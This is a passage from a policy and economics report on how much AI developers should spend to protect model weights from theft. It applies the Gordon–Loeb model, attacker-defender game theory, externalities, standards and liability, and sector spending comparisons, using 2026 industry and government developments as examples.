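Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports the best-known success. Version 150 of Mozilla's Firefox browser, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla had previously aimed to make attacks so expensive that even the richest attackers would hesitate. It now thinks it can do better, because "the defects are finite" and AI makes all of them cheap to find. Until now, an attacker could spend months looking for one flaw that the defenders' automated tools had missed. If the defenders' tools can find everything a human expert can, the attacker loses that advantage.

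The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Evidence from the rest of 2026 suggests that this is difficult.

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 publicly recorded flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Yet the median time from report to fix in one large disclosure programme stayed between 96 and 119 days, as it had every year since 2016. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5–26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. Old flaws also showed no sign of running out. Among flaws of known age, people reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

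Attacks hadn't sped up noticeably either. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws stayed at two to five days. Lbath and colleagues couldn't tell whether defenders were keeping up or attackers hadn't yet made much use of AI. The list also covers only detected attacks, so it provides little information about secret state operations.

Pesoli and colleagues explain that cheap searching doesn't automatically lead to cheap fixing, because someone still has to check each report and write, review and release each repair. In their hypothetical example, a company examines 1,000 suspected flaws, of which 200 are real. Searching costs $1,000 per suspected flaw, checking costs another $200, and repairing and releasing costs $5,000 per real flaw, so each fix costs $11,000 in total. If AI cuts the cost of searching to $10 per suspected flaw, each fix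 still costs $6,050, more than half the original amount. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which defenders have to improve both finding and fixing to stay ahead of attackers who use AI.

AI can write repairs too, but it isn't clearly better at this than at attacking. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems both tasks in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* Of 209 publicly known flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 175 and exploited 161, but that difference could be due to chance. In five software environments whose flaws were not public, repair scores were higher in two and attack scores in three.

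A repair may also stop only the attack the defender has already seen. Heldt and colleagues found that after a defending system had blocked the original attack, another one worked in 92 of 524 test periods, or about 18%. Some of these periods covered unfinished work, so the failure rate for final repairs could differ. A developer should still test an AI-written repair against new attacks before relying on it.

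AI developers are better placed than most companies to benefit from using AI to secure their code. Lbath and colleagues found that companies searching their own code seem to have gained the most so far, probably because the people who receive the reports can also fix the code. An AI developer owns much of the software around its weights and can search it with a new model before outsiders have access to that model. It can also use AI to remove code it doesn't need. One company used a language model to trim OpenSSH, a common program for remote logins, and removed a fifth of the code that an outsider could reach before logging in.

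These tools help much less against bribed employees, altered chips and break-ins. Suppose AI halved the cost of closing two software routes in the five-route example. The developer could then cut the chance of theft to 9.6% for $80 million instead of $100 million. But if it closed only those two routes, the state would still have a 99.2% chance of stealing the weights.

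## The Gordon–Loeb model of how much to spend

A developer can calculate how much to spend on security if it knows how much a theft would cost it and how far extra spending would lower the chance of one. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model for this calculation. The model is best known for the rule that a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on extra security. Active Cyber (2026), a trade blog, counts more than 2,100 citations of the model, over 160 of them since 2025.

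### Spending until a dollar saves only a dollar

Gordon and Loeb considered a company that has one set of information to protect and decides once how much to add to its existing security. They used four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.
- L, the potential loss, is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks.
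- z is the extra spending.
- S(z, v), the breach function, is the chance that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z.

Without extra spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers it to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is:

(v − S(z, v))L − z

The company chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. Gordon and Loeb assumed that every extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore keep spending until the next dollar would lower its expected loss by one dollar. If even the first dollar would lower the expected loss by less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing extra.

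To get an actual budget, the company needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb gave two families of formulas:

- First family: S = v / (αz + 1)^β
- Second family: S = v^(αz + 1)

The numbers α (above 0) and β (at least 1) determine how much spending reduces the chance of a breach. In the first family with β = 1, spending 1/α halves that chance, and cutting it to a quarter takes three times as much in total. In the second family, each further halving costs the same as the last.

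For the first family, one more dollar lowers the expected loss by αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1) dollars. Setting this equal to 1 gives (αz + 1)^(β+1) = αβvL, so the best amount to spend is:

z = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If αβvL is 1 or less, the best amount is zero.

### Where the 37% comes from

Dividing the best z by vL gives the share of the expected loss that the company should spend. In the first family, this share is at most (β/(β+1))^(β+1). That limit is 25% when β = 1 and 30% when β = 2, and it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, as β grows. In the second family, the maximum share is 1/e. For most values of α, the best share is well below the limit for either family.

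Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that the rule also holds for many other breach functions. They must be log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

To prove this, suppose the company has spent the best amount, z, and still expects to lose R. The last dollar spent reduced the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the expected loss before any spending must have been at least R × e^(z/R). Spending as a share of that original loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R). This expression is largest when z equals R, where its value is 1/e.

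Lelarge also described a situation that meets the condition, in which a company can buy several independent protections that each cut the chance of a breach by some percentage. If the company starts with those that give the largest percentage cut per dollar, each later purchase will give a smaller percentage cut per dollar. This resembles adding independent layers of defence, but the proof requires that the company can buy any fraction of a protection, which isn't possible with something like a shielded building.

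### An example with model weights

Suppose a developer faces a 20% chance that someone steals its weights this year, and that a theft would cost it $10 billion. The 20% covers both the chance that someone tries and the chance that they succeed, which is how *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) defines v. The expected loss is $2 billion, and dividing by e gives a ceiling on security spending of about $740 million.

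The ceiling is not a recommended budget. Under the first family with β = 1, this developer's best budget depends on how well its spending works, as the table shows.

| Spending that would halve the chance of theft | Best budget | Share of expected loss | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $131 million | 7% | 1.4% |
| $100 million | $347 million | 17% | 4.5% |
| $500 million | $500 million | 25% | 10% |
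| $1 billion | $414 million | 21% | 14% |
| $2 billion | $0 | 0% | 20% |

The best security budget is small when a little money removes most of the risk, and also when spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. Two developers with the same expected loss could therefore be right to spend very different amounts.

Spending up to the ceiling is best only in the second family, and only if every $510 million spent halves the remaining chance of theft. The developer would then lower the chance from 20% to 7.4% and still expect to lose about $740 million from theft.

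All of these sums are for security beyond what the developer already has. They also depend on a guess about the chance of theft. If the true chance were 2%, the ceiling would be $74 million.

An error in the estimated loss changes the best budget less than it changes the ceiling. Suppose spending $100 million would halve the chance of theft. If the loss were $40 billion instead of $10 billion, the ceiling would be four times as high, but the best budget would rise only from $347 million to $794 million.

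### Why the most vulnerable asset may not come first

Whether a manager should spend the most on whatever an attacker could steal most easily depends on which of the two families applies. The table uses values from Gordon and Loeb's own examples: L = $400,000, α = 0.00001 and, in the first family, β = 1.

| Vulnerability | Best spending, first family | Best spending, second family |
|---|---|---|
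| 10% | $0 | $0 |
| 30% | $10,000 | $31,000 |
| 50% | $41,000 | $47,000 |
| 70% | $67,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $90,000 | $0 |

In the second family, very vulnerable information costs too much to protect. Gordon and Loeb gave the example of a company trying to sell a business unit. So many people know about the sale that even mild secrecy might cost more than it is worth. The same may be true of a model's architecture, which many employees know. If so, the developer should spend the money on protecting the weights instead.

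*Investing in Cybersecurity* has an example in which the most vulnerable information gets less money for the opposite reason. A hypothetical manufacturer has two databases worth $100 million each, one with a 60% chance of a breach and the other with an 80% chance. The example assumes that spending works best where vulnerability is highest. The first database should get $4 million and the second only $3 million, because $3 million is enough to cut the second one's chance of a breach to about 1%.

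In the second family, no amount of spending helps when v is exactly 1, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. Willemson argued in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that this can't describe a real threat. For instance, a server with no password is completely vulnerable, but adding a login costs very little. A developer should check whether a cheap control would fix the problem before giving up on an exposed asset.

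### Where the 37% rule fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their rule held for every breach function that met their assumptions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) that it doesn't. His counterexample was S = v(1 − z/b)^k, which reaches zero when the company has spent b. As k falls towards 2, the most that it can be optimal to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss.

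Gordon and Loeb required that the chance of a breach never reach zero. Willemson met this requirement by changing the function only for spending above the best amount, which left the result intact. He then dropped a smoothness condition, which allowed k to fall towards 1 and the share to approach 100%.

The share gets so high because returns hardly diminish when k is close to 1. Suppose spending reduced the $2 billion expected loss in the earlier example at a steady rate, and $1.9 billion eliminated it. Each dollar would save about $1.05, so the developer should spend the full $1.9 billion, or 95% of its expected loss.

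Hausken (2006) tried other shapes of returns, including the S-shape that a developer may face when it has to close many routes. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) summarise the results in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*. Under some of these shapes, the best spending can exceed 37% of the expected loss, and it can jump when vulnerability rises only a little.

Krutilla and colleagues also credit Baryshnikov (2012) with proving that log-convexity is necessary for the rule. Lelarge's proof shows that log-convexity is sufficient, but it can't be necessary in every case, because a function whose best share never exceeds 25% could break the condition slightly and still stay far below 37%. A developer can rely on the rule if its returns meet the condition, and otherwise has to work out the best budget directly.

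Large one-off purchases also break the rule. Gordon and Loeb assumed the company already had a security team and basic systems, so extra spending involved no new fixed costs. They noted that a fixed cost of F raises total spending, as a share of the expected loss, by F/vL. In the example with a $2 billion expected loss, a $500 million shielded building would add 25 percentage points, raising the ceiling from 37% to 62%, provided the whole project was still worth its cost.

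Security levels also come in steps, since a developer gets little credit for meeting half of SL4. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) adapts the model to a planned Japanese government scheme that will rate companies' security from three to five stars. In this version, a company compares whole ranks instead of adjusting its spending dollar by dollar. The paper's simulations suggest that generous subsidies for the three-star rank could weaken the incentive to pursue four stars.

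An AI developer choosing between security levels should compare all of them, not just its current level and the next one. Suppose a theft would cost $10 billion and the chance of theft at SL3 is 20%, so the expected loss is $2 billion. Reaching SL4 would cost $300 million and lower the chance to 18%, while reaching SL5 would cost $1 billion in total and lower it to 5%. SL4 would reduce the expected loss by only $200 million, so a developer that looked one step ahead would stay at SL3. But SL5 would reduce it by $1.5 billion, which is $500 million more than SL5 costs. That $1 billion cost is 50% of the expected loss at SL3, well above the supposed ceiling.

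### One period, one asset, a known loss and a fixed attacker

The original model covers a single period, so in effect it treats everything the company buys as worthless by the end. Krutilla and colleagues built a version in which security equipment, software and skills lose value gradually over years. If a developer requires a 10% yearly return on its money and its security assets lose 20% of their value each year, holding a dollar's worth of them costs 30 cents a year instead of a dollar.

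This makes a large difference in the example where $100 million halves the chance of theft. In the original model, the developer spends $347 million every year, which leaves a 4.5% chance of theft. In the longer-term version, the developer builds up $716 million of security assets, spends $143 million a year to maintain them, and lowers the chance to 2.4%. A developer that judges durable controls by a single year's benefit will therefore buy too few of them.

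In another extension, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while, so the company spends more after an attack and less as the danger fades. This makes sense for frequent attacks that the company notices and for controls it can strengthen quickly. It is less useful against a state that steals weights in secret, or for a building that takes years to finish.

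Gordon and Loeb also acknowledged that they hadn't modelled spending that protects several sets of information at once. Much of an AI developer's spending does this, so the developer should add up the losses that a control prevents across all its models.

The assumption of a known loss is harder to fix. Gordon and Loeb treated the loss as a fixed amount that the company can estimate, and said that their model was not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. They also assumed that the company is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $100 million. A company that a theft could bankrupt would consider the 1% chance worse and, as they noted, should spend more.

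The weights of a leading model could easily fall into the category that Gordon and Loeb excluded. The 37% rule is therefore most useful for a developer's ordinary commercial losses. It also leaves out harm to other people unless the developer adds that harm to L.

Finally, Gordon and Loeb assumed a single threat and a fixed chance of attack, but real attackers may adapt to a developer's defences. Kanai and Matsuura describe an earlier extension by Matsuura in which spending also makes an attack less likely. If this deterrent effect is strong enough, a company should spend heavily even on very vulnerable information, contrary to the result for the second family.

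A single breach function also hides the differences between attacker tiers, so a developer would do better to estimate a separate function for each tier.

### Evidence from real companies

Researchers have tested the model mainly on Japanese data. Tanaka and Matsuura (2005) studied computer viruses that spread by email and found that the second family fitted the data better than the first. Willemson called this evidence "rather remote", because Tanaka and Matsuura compared only those two families and several breach functions could produce the same measurements. Liu, Tanaka and Matsuura (2008) used a survey of Japanese companies to examine how vulnerability relates to the effects of security spending, and reported only weak support for the model.

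The model's supporters describe the evidence more favourably. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, said tests had "at least partially confirmed" the model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites work by Tanaka and colleagues as confirming that the best amount to spend doesn't always rise with vulnerability. Even if that is right, it doesn't confirm the 37% rule, which depends on the exact shape of the breach function.

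No published work seems to apply the model to an AI developer. One obstacle is estimating α and β, which *Calibration of the Gordon-Loeb Models for the Probability of Security Breaches* (Naldi and Flamini, 2017) calls an "elusive issue". Its method fits the two numbers to a company's record of security spending and losses over several periods. A developer that has never detected a theft of its weights has no such losses to use. It could ask experts how much each control would lower the chance of theft, but RAND's experts disagreed most about the controls against states, where the most money is at stake.

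## Attackers who adapt and losses that fall on others

The Gordon–Loeb model treats the attacker as fixed and counts only the developer's own loss. But real attackers respond to defences, and most of the damage from stolen model weights may fall on people other than the developer. Attackers' responses mainly affect where a developer should spend its money, while this outside loss mainly affects how much it should spend.

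### A contest between two budgets

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) describes a simple contest between a defender and an attacker. Each chooses how much effort to make, and the chance of a break-in depends on the difference between their efforts. Each side adds effort as long as one more unit is worth more than it costs.

Suppose a unit of defence costs a developer $3 million, and a unit of attack that cancels it costs a state $1 million. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion, and the state values the weights at $4 billion. The developer stops adding defences when another unit would lower the chance of theft by only 0.03 percentage points, because that reduction is worth $3 million to the developer, the same as the unit's cost. At that point, another unit of attack would raise the chance of theft by about 0.03 points. That increase is worth $1.2 million to the state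 and costs $1 million, so the state buys the unit. The developer then adds more defences, and the two sides escalate until one reaches the limit of its resources.

If a unit of defence cost $2 million instead, the developer would keep adding defence until another unit lowered the chance by only 0.02 points. A unit of attack would then be worth $800,000 to the state, which is less than it costs, so the state would not attack. Under Varian's general rule, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost per unit of effort to value at stake. A modest fall in the cost of defence can therefore deter an attacker that the developer would otherwise have to spend all its resources fighting.

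The rule covers only small changes in effort, which makes it too optimistic. If defence has diminishing returns, each unit the attacker cancels makes the next one more valuable to cancel. A state might therefore gain nothing from one unit of attack but a lot from a hundred.

### Attackers who take the cheapest route

In Varian's contest, all effort is interchangeable. He contrasts this with weakest-link problems, in which security depends on the least protected point. Suppose a criminal group could reach the weights by three routes, which would cost it $2 million, $5 million and $10 million, and each $1 million the developer spends on a route adds $1 million to the group's cost there. If the developer spends $3 million on the hardest route, the group still needs only $2 million. Spending that money on the easiest route instead would raise the amount the group needs to $5 million.

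The developer should split its next $10 million equally between the two easier routes, which brings the group's cost to $10 million on each of the three. After that, raising the group's cost by another $1 million takes $3 million of spending, because the developer has to strengthen all three routes.

The earlier calculation assumed that attackers might try every route. If an attacker tries only the easiest one, the developer has even more reason to make the routes about equally hard. How hard each route is for the attacker matters, not how much the developer has spent on it, and that difficulty varies between attackers. A foreign intelligence service, for example, can recruit an employee much more easily than a lone hacker can.

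The same problem arises when several companies hold the weights. Varian found that security then tends to settle at the level chosen by the company with the least to gain from it relative to its costs. A cloud supplier that would lose a $100 million contract has much less reason to invest than a developer that would lose $10 billion. Security also tends to fall as more companies join, because at least one is likely to find it expensive. The developer can pay suppliers to do more or keep the weights in fewer places.

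### Waiting to see what attackers try

A developer often doesn't know which route is easiest. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) model a defender who knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. In each round, the defender decides which of 25 threats to block. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack still available, if it is profitable.

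The table compares a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more later. An uncertainty of 0 means the defender's estimates are exactly right.

| Uncertainty | Defences bought with one chance | Return on spending | Defences bought at first if more can follow | Rounds with an attack | Return on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
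| 4 | 0 | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

When uncertainty is moderate, a defender that can wait buys fewer defences at first. It suffers more attacks but earns a higher return, because it pays for fewer defences it never needed. When uncertainty is high, a defender with only one chance to buy defences does best to buy none.

Attackers adapted similarly when British banks introduced chips and PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals began using cloned cards at foreign cash machines, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then gave customers devices that checked PINs for online payments too.

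This strategy depends on surviving the first attack. In Böhme and Moore's example, each attack costs the defender $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. Suppose an AI developer has ten possible gaps that would each cost $1 million to close, and attackers will use only one of them. Closing all ten costs $10 million, while waiting costs $1 million plus the damage from one attack. Waiting is cheaper only if that attack does less than $9 million of damage. A break-in to a sales database may do less damage than that, but a $10 billion theft of model weights would not. A state that copies weights secretly may also leave no sign of which gap it used, so the developer may not know which one to close.

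Böhme and Moore found that large set-up costs are another reason to buy more defences early, at least when uncertainty is moderate.

A developer can learn from attacks without suffering them, by hiring testers or hearing about break-ins at other companies. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had a voluntary agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. The six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Meserole directs. He said companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows them to share.

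### Pushing attackers towards a rival

An attacker may also choose between companies. Böhme and Moore cite research showing that criminals who run networks of hijacked computers concentrate on the most careless internet providers and move on only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* models this behaviour in a "weakest target" game, where only the least protected participant is at risk. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extend the Gordon–Loeb model to include attacks that security spending diverts elsewhere.

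Suppose two developers have similar models, and a state tries once a year to steal from whichever developer is easier to rob. At first an attempt on either would succeed 40% of the time and the state picks at random, so each developer faces a 20% chance of theft each year. The first developer then improves its security, which cuts an attempt's chance of success there to 20%. The state now always targets the second developer, whose risk doubles to 40%.

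The first developer has reduced its own expected loss by $2 billion, but the chance that the state gets one of the models is still 40%. If the second developer matches the first's security, that chance falls to 20%. Competition to avoid being the easier target can therefore improve security across the industry, but only if the weaker company can afford to respond and knows it needs to.

How far attacks shift depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal group looking for any capable model will probably move to an easier target, whereas a state that wants one company's unreleased model won't. A leading state can run enough OC4 operations to attack both developers, so its scarcer OC5 operations are more likely to shift from one to the other. Automation may also make attackers less selective. Meserole expects them to find it worthwhile to target poorly defended organisations that previously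 didn't justify a skilled attacker's effort.

### Damage the developer doesn't pay for

A stolen model could help whoever obtained it attack hospitals, spy on governments or develop weapons, and the developer would bear little of the harm. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that even companies acting rationally can spend too little on security when the losses fall on others.

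Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015) extended the Gordon–Loeb model to include outside losses. They found that counting these losses raises the ceiling on what a company should spend by about 37% of the expected outside loss. Suppose the theft that would cost the developer $10 billion would also cost other people $50 billion. At a 20% chance of theft, the expected outside loss is $10 billion, and the ceiling rises from about $740 million to about $4.4 billion.

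As before, the best budget can be well below the ceiling. The next table uses the breach function from the earlier example, the first family with β = 1.

| Spending that would halve the chance of theft | Best budget for the developer | Best budget for everyone | Remaining chance of theft under each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $131 million | $336 million | 1.4% and 0.6% |
| $100 million | $347 million | $995 million | 4.5% and 1.8% |
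| $500 million | $500 million | $1.9 billion | 10% and 4.1% |
| $1 billion | $414 million | $2.5 billion | 14% and 5.8% |
| $2 billion | $0 | $2.9 billion | 20% and 8.2% |

In the second row, moving from the budget that is best for the developer to the one that is best for everyone costs an extra $648 million. This reduces other people's expected losses by about $1.3 billion but the developer's by only $265 million, so a developer that considers only its own interests won't do it.

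The gap in dollars grows as security gets more expensive. In the last row, the developer would spend nothing extra, although spending $2.9 billion would be worthwhile for everyone together. Protection against states is the most expensive kind, so a developer's own interests are probably the poorest guide to how much to spend on it.

Nobody has a good estimate of the outside loss. In the second row, the best budget for everyone would be $448 million if the outside loss were $5 billion and about $3.1 billion if it were $500 billion. Some of the developer's own loss, such as sales that move to a competitor, may be someone else's gain, and a full account of everyone's gains and losses would leave that part out.

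### Why a race makes developers spend less

Nevo argues that companies underinvest in security partly because some losses fall on others and partly because of competition. As evidence, Nevo points to Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, which called for only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

Suppose moving to SL4 would cost each of two rival developers $300 million and reduce its expected loss by $800 million. The upgrade would also delay a developer's next model, so a developer that upgraded alone would lose $1 billion of sales to its rival. If both upgraded, neither would lose sales and each would be $500 million better off.

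Yet each developer does better by staying at SL3, whatever its rival does. If the rival also stays at SL3, upgrading leaves the developer $500 million worse off. If the rival upgrades, the developer gains $500 million by upgrading too, but $1 billion by staying at SL3 and taking the sales. Both therefore stay at SL3, even though both would be better off if both upgraded.

The trap disappears if a developer that upgrades alone would lose less than $500 million in sales from the delay, because each developer would then upgrade without any agreement. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for neglecting controls that hardly slow research, such as hardware login keys.

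### Standards and liability

A mandatory standard would remove the penalty for upgrading first and raise the weakest developers' security, which may determine whether a thief gets a dangerous model at all. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, tested this idea in a simulation that began with 5,000 companies and 50 ransomware gangs. When companies chose their own security spending, they eventually lost all their wealth, even though each always chose the option with the best expected result for itself. The gangs robbed weakly protected companies first and used the money to attack better protected ones.

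When companies had to spend at least 1% of their resources on security each round, they still lost everything, but now most of their wealth went on security. With a 2% minimum, attacks stopped within about 50 rounds, and companies kept much of their wealth while spending less on security in total. Higher minimums only added unnecessary spending. Making insurance compulsory changed little.

These percentages don't apply to AI developers. The simulation covers ransomware and assumes a particular relationship between spending and protection, and its main version leaves out economic growth. States also don't need to rob weak companies to fund their operations, although a stolen model that was good at hacking could help the thief attack another developer. The simulation is more useful for showing that a standard set too low can be expensive and still fail.

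Choosing the right standard for AI developers would be difficult. Experts disagree about which defenses work against states, and AI is changing what attackers can do, so a fixed checklist could soon be out of date. A demanding standard could also drive out small developers whose models pose little danger, unless it applied only above some level of capability. And a national standard wouldn't bind foreign developers, so a thief might find a similar model abroad.

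Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, so a federal mandate looks unlikely soon.

Liability would make a developer pay for the harm that follows a theft, while letting it choose its own controls. If a developer expected to pay for the full $50 billion outside loss in the example, the security budget that was best for it would also be best for society. But victims might never learn that an attacker had used a stolen model, and would find it hard to prove if they did. A company also can't pay more than it has. If it could pay only $20 billion of the outside loss, the ceiling on its spending would be about $2.2 billion instead of $4.4 billion.

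The form of liability matters too. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Varian shows that this can work when one company can provide all the security, but not when every company must do its part. A cloud supplier that expected the developer to compensate it fully for a theft would have little reason to protect its own systems. A negligence rule avoids this by making a company pay only if it failed to take a required level of care. But a court would then have to decide what that level was, which is much the same problem a regulator faces when writing a standard.

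### Publicly funded security

Some security work is worth doing only if several developers share the cost. Suppose a tamper-resistant chip design would cost $500 million to develop and would reduce expected loss by $200 million at each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but splitting the cost would leave the five $500 million ahead in total. Each would still prefer to let the others pay. Public funding avoids that problem, and is easier to justify if the chip also prevents losses to people outside these companies.

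Nevo's 2025 proposal for a national sprint towards SL5 would have the US government fund much of this work over two to three years. The White House would coordinate the effort. Defence research agencies would develop tools for rewriting insecure software and proving that code has certain security properties. The government would share some of its anti-tampering technology with industry, map the supply chains for AI hardware and software, and perhaps stockpile critical parts. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' logins, methods that commercial testers can't fully imitate.

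Nevo argues that this would let developers adopt SL5 quickly if it became necessary, without slowing AI research in the meantime. But developing the tools doesn't remove the reasons for not using them. A developer that would lose sales by working on an isolated network would still lose them if the government designed the network, so public funding would probably have to come with requirements or payments for adoption. Taxpayers might also object to helping very rich companies protect their products.

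Leaders surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked partnerships for joint public and private investment sixth in importance for AI security. Some contributors work for Irregular, which could profit from several of the paper's recommendations, including those on partnerships and auditing. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

The top-ranked priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. In Varian's contest, a credible threat of retaliation would make attacking less worthwhile, which no developer could easily do alone. The threat would work only if the government could identify the attacker and was willing to retaliate.

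**Shared facilities** spread the cost of buildings, guards and specialist staff. Companies would help to run Nevo's government-owned SL5 sites, much as with the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. But a site that held several companies' models would be more valuable to an attacker. Suppose five developers each face a 5% annual chance of having their model stolen from separate buildings, or a 2% annual chance of losing all five models from a shared one. Sharing cuts the expected number of stolen models from 0.25 to 0.1 a year, but a single failure would expose all five. Developers would also have to trust the government and one another with access to the site.

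**Government vetting** would fill the gaps in private background checks. Nevo suggests that CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency design the checks, with changes to employment law if necessary, and notes that the US already has special rules for nuclear workers. If every developer used the same checks, a state could not send a rejected recruit to a less careful developer. However, the checks could slow hiring, and candidates might be unable to challenge a rejection based on secret evidence. Vetting only the few people who can move weights or disable safeguards would reduce both problems.

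### The White House Accord and weight security

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

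The companies later agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

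Neither account mentions theft of model weights. The controls concern what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they break into other systems. Some could also make theft harder, since a network that confines a model may obstruct a thief. A company could choose to have its auditor examine weight security too, but it could apparently meet every deadline without getting any closer to SL4.

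Two other government measures come closer. Fortune (2026) describes a separate voluntary framework under which the government reviews new models, reportedly for up to 30 days. During the review, companies are to keep the model in a high-security environment, record access in detail and limit their employees' use. This would help against insiders, but only during the review, and a thief could wait until it ended.

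Another Fortune article reports that in June the government also used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen security before their release. A developer that could lose months of sales this way has a strong financial reason to invest in security beforehand. But the administration has kept its review framework private, which makes it harder for developers to know how much security is enough.

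## What AI developers and other sectors spend on security

There is no clear public standard for how much security is enough, so a developer may look at what other organisations spend instead of guessing how likely a theft is and how much damage it would do. Large organisations have more to protect, so comparisons usually divide security spending by a measure of size, such as IT budget, revenue, number of employees or total costs. The choice of measure makes an unusually large difference for AI developers.

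### The denominator problem

At a bank or a retailer, the IT department runs systems that the rest of the business uses and the security team protects them, so it makes some sense to compare the security budget with the IT budget. At an AI developer, the computers that train and run models are the core of the business. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on security, $400 million on laptops, email and other office systems, and $18 billion on computing for its models. Its security spending equals 50% of the office IT budget but only about 1% of its whole technology budget, and the company can accurately quote whichever figure suits it.

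Security's share of total cost has a clearer meaning, but computing makes up most of that cost. If this developer doubled its computing to train a larger model, security's share would fall by nearly half, even if every control worked as well as before. Some security costs rise with computing, because each new data centre needs guards and inspections. Others hardly change, such as the cost of vetting the 20 people allowed to copy the weights.

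Accounting choices also affect the cost of computing. The research group Epoch AI models a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre owned by a large US cloud company and estimates that it costs about $8.5 billion a year. The annual cost is about $7 billion if the servers and network equipment last seven years, and about $13 billion if they last three. A $100 million security programme would therefore make up 1.4% of the annual cost with the longer equipment life and 0.8% with the shorter one. The model has separate items for energy, water, land, taxes and external cabling, but none for security, so any guards' wages would come under a broader heading such as labour.

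Two developers with identical protection could report very different security budgets. Many developers rent computing capacity, and the rent covers the supplier's guards, locks and security staff. A developer that owns its data centres pays for these directly.

Revenue has the opposite problem from computing, because at a successful AI company it can grow much faster than any security team. The table uses Anthropic's accounts to show how much the choice of measure matters. The figures come from the prospectus that the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The last column starts from an invented figure of $50 million for Anthropic's security spending in the first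 half of 2025 and gives the amount that would have kept security's share constant a year later.

| Measure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Security budget needed to keep the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $192 million |
| Personnel | about $540 million | $3.2 billion | $293 million |
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | $700 million |

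If the company had quadrupled its security budget to $200 million, security spending would have grown slightly faster than computing spending but fallen from 4.3% of revenue to 1.2%.

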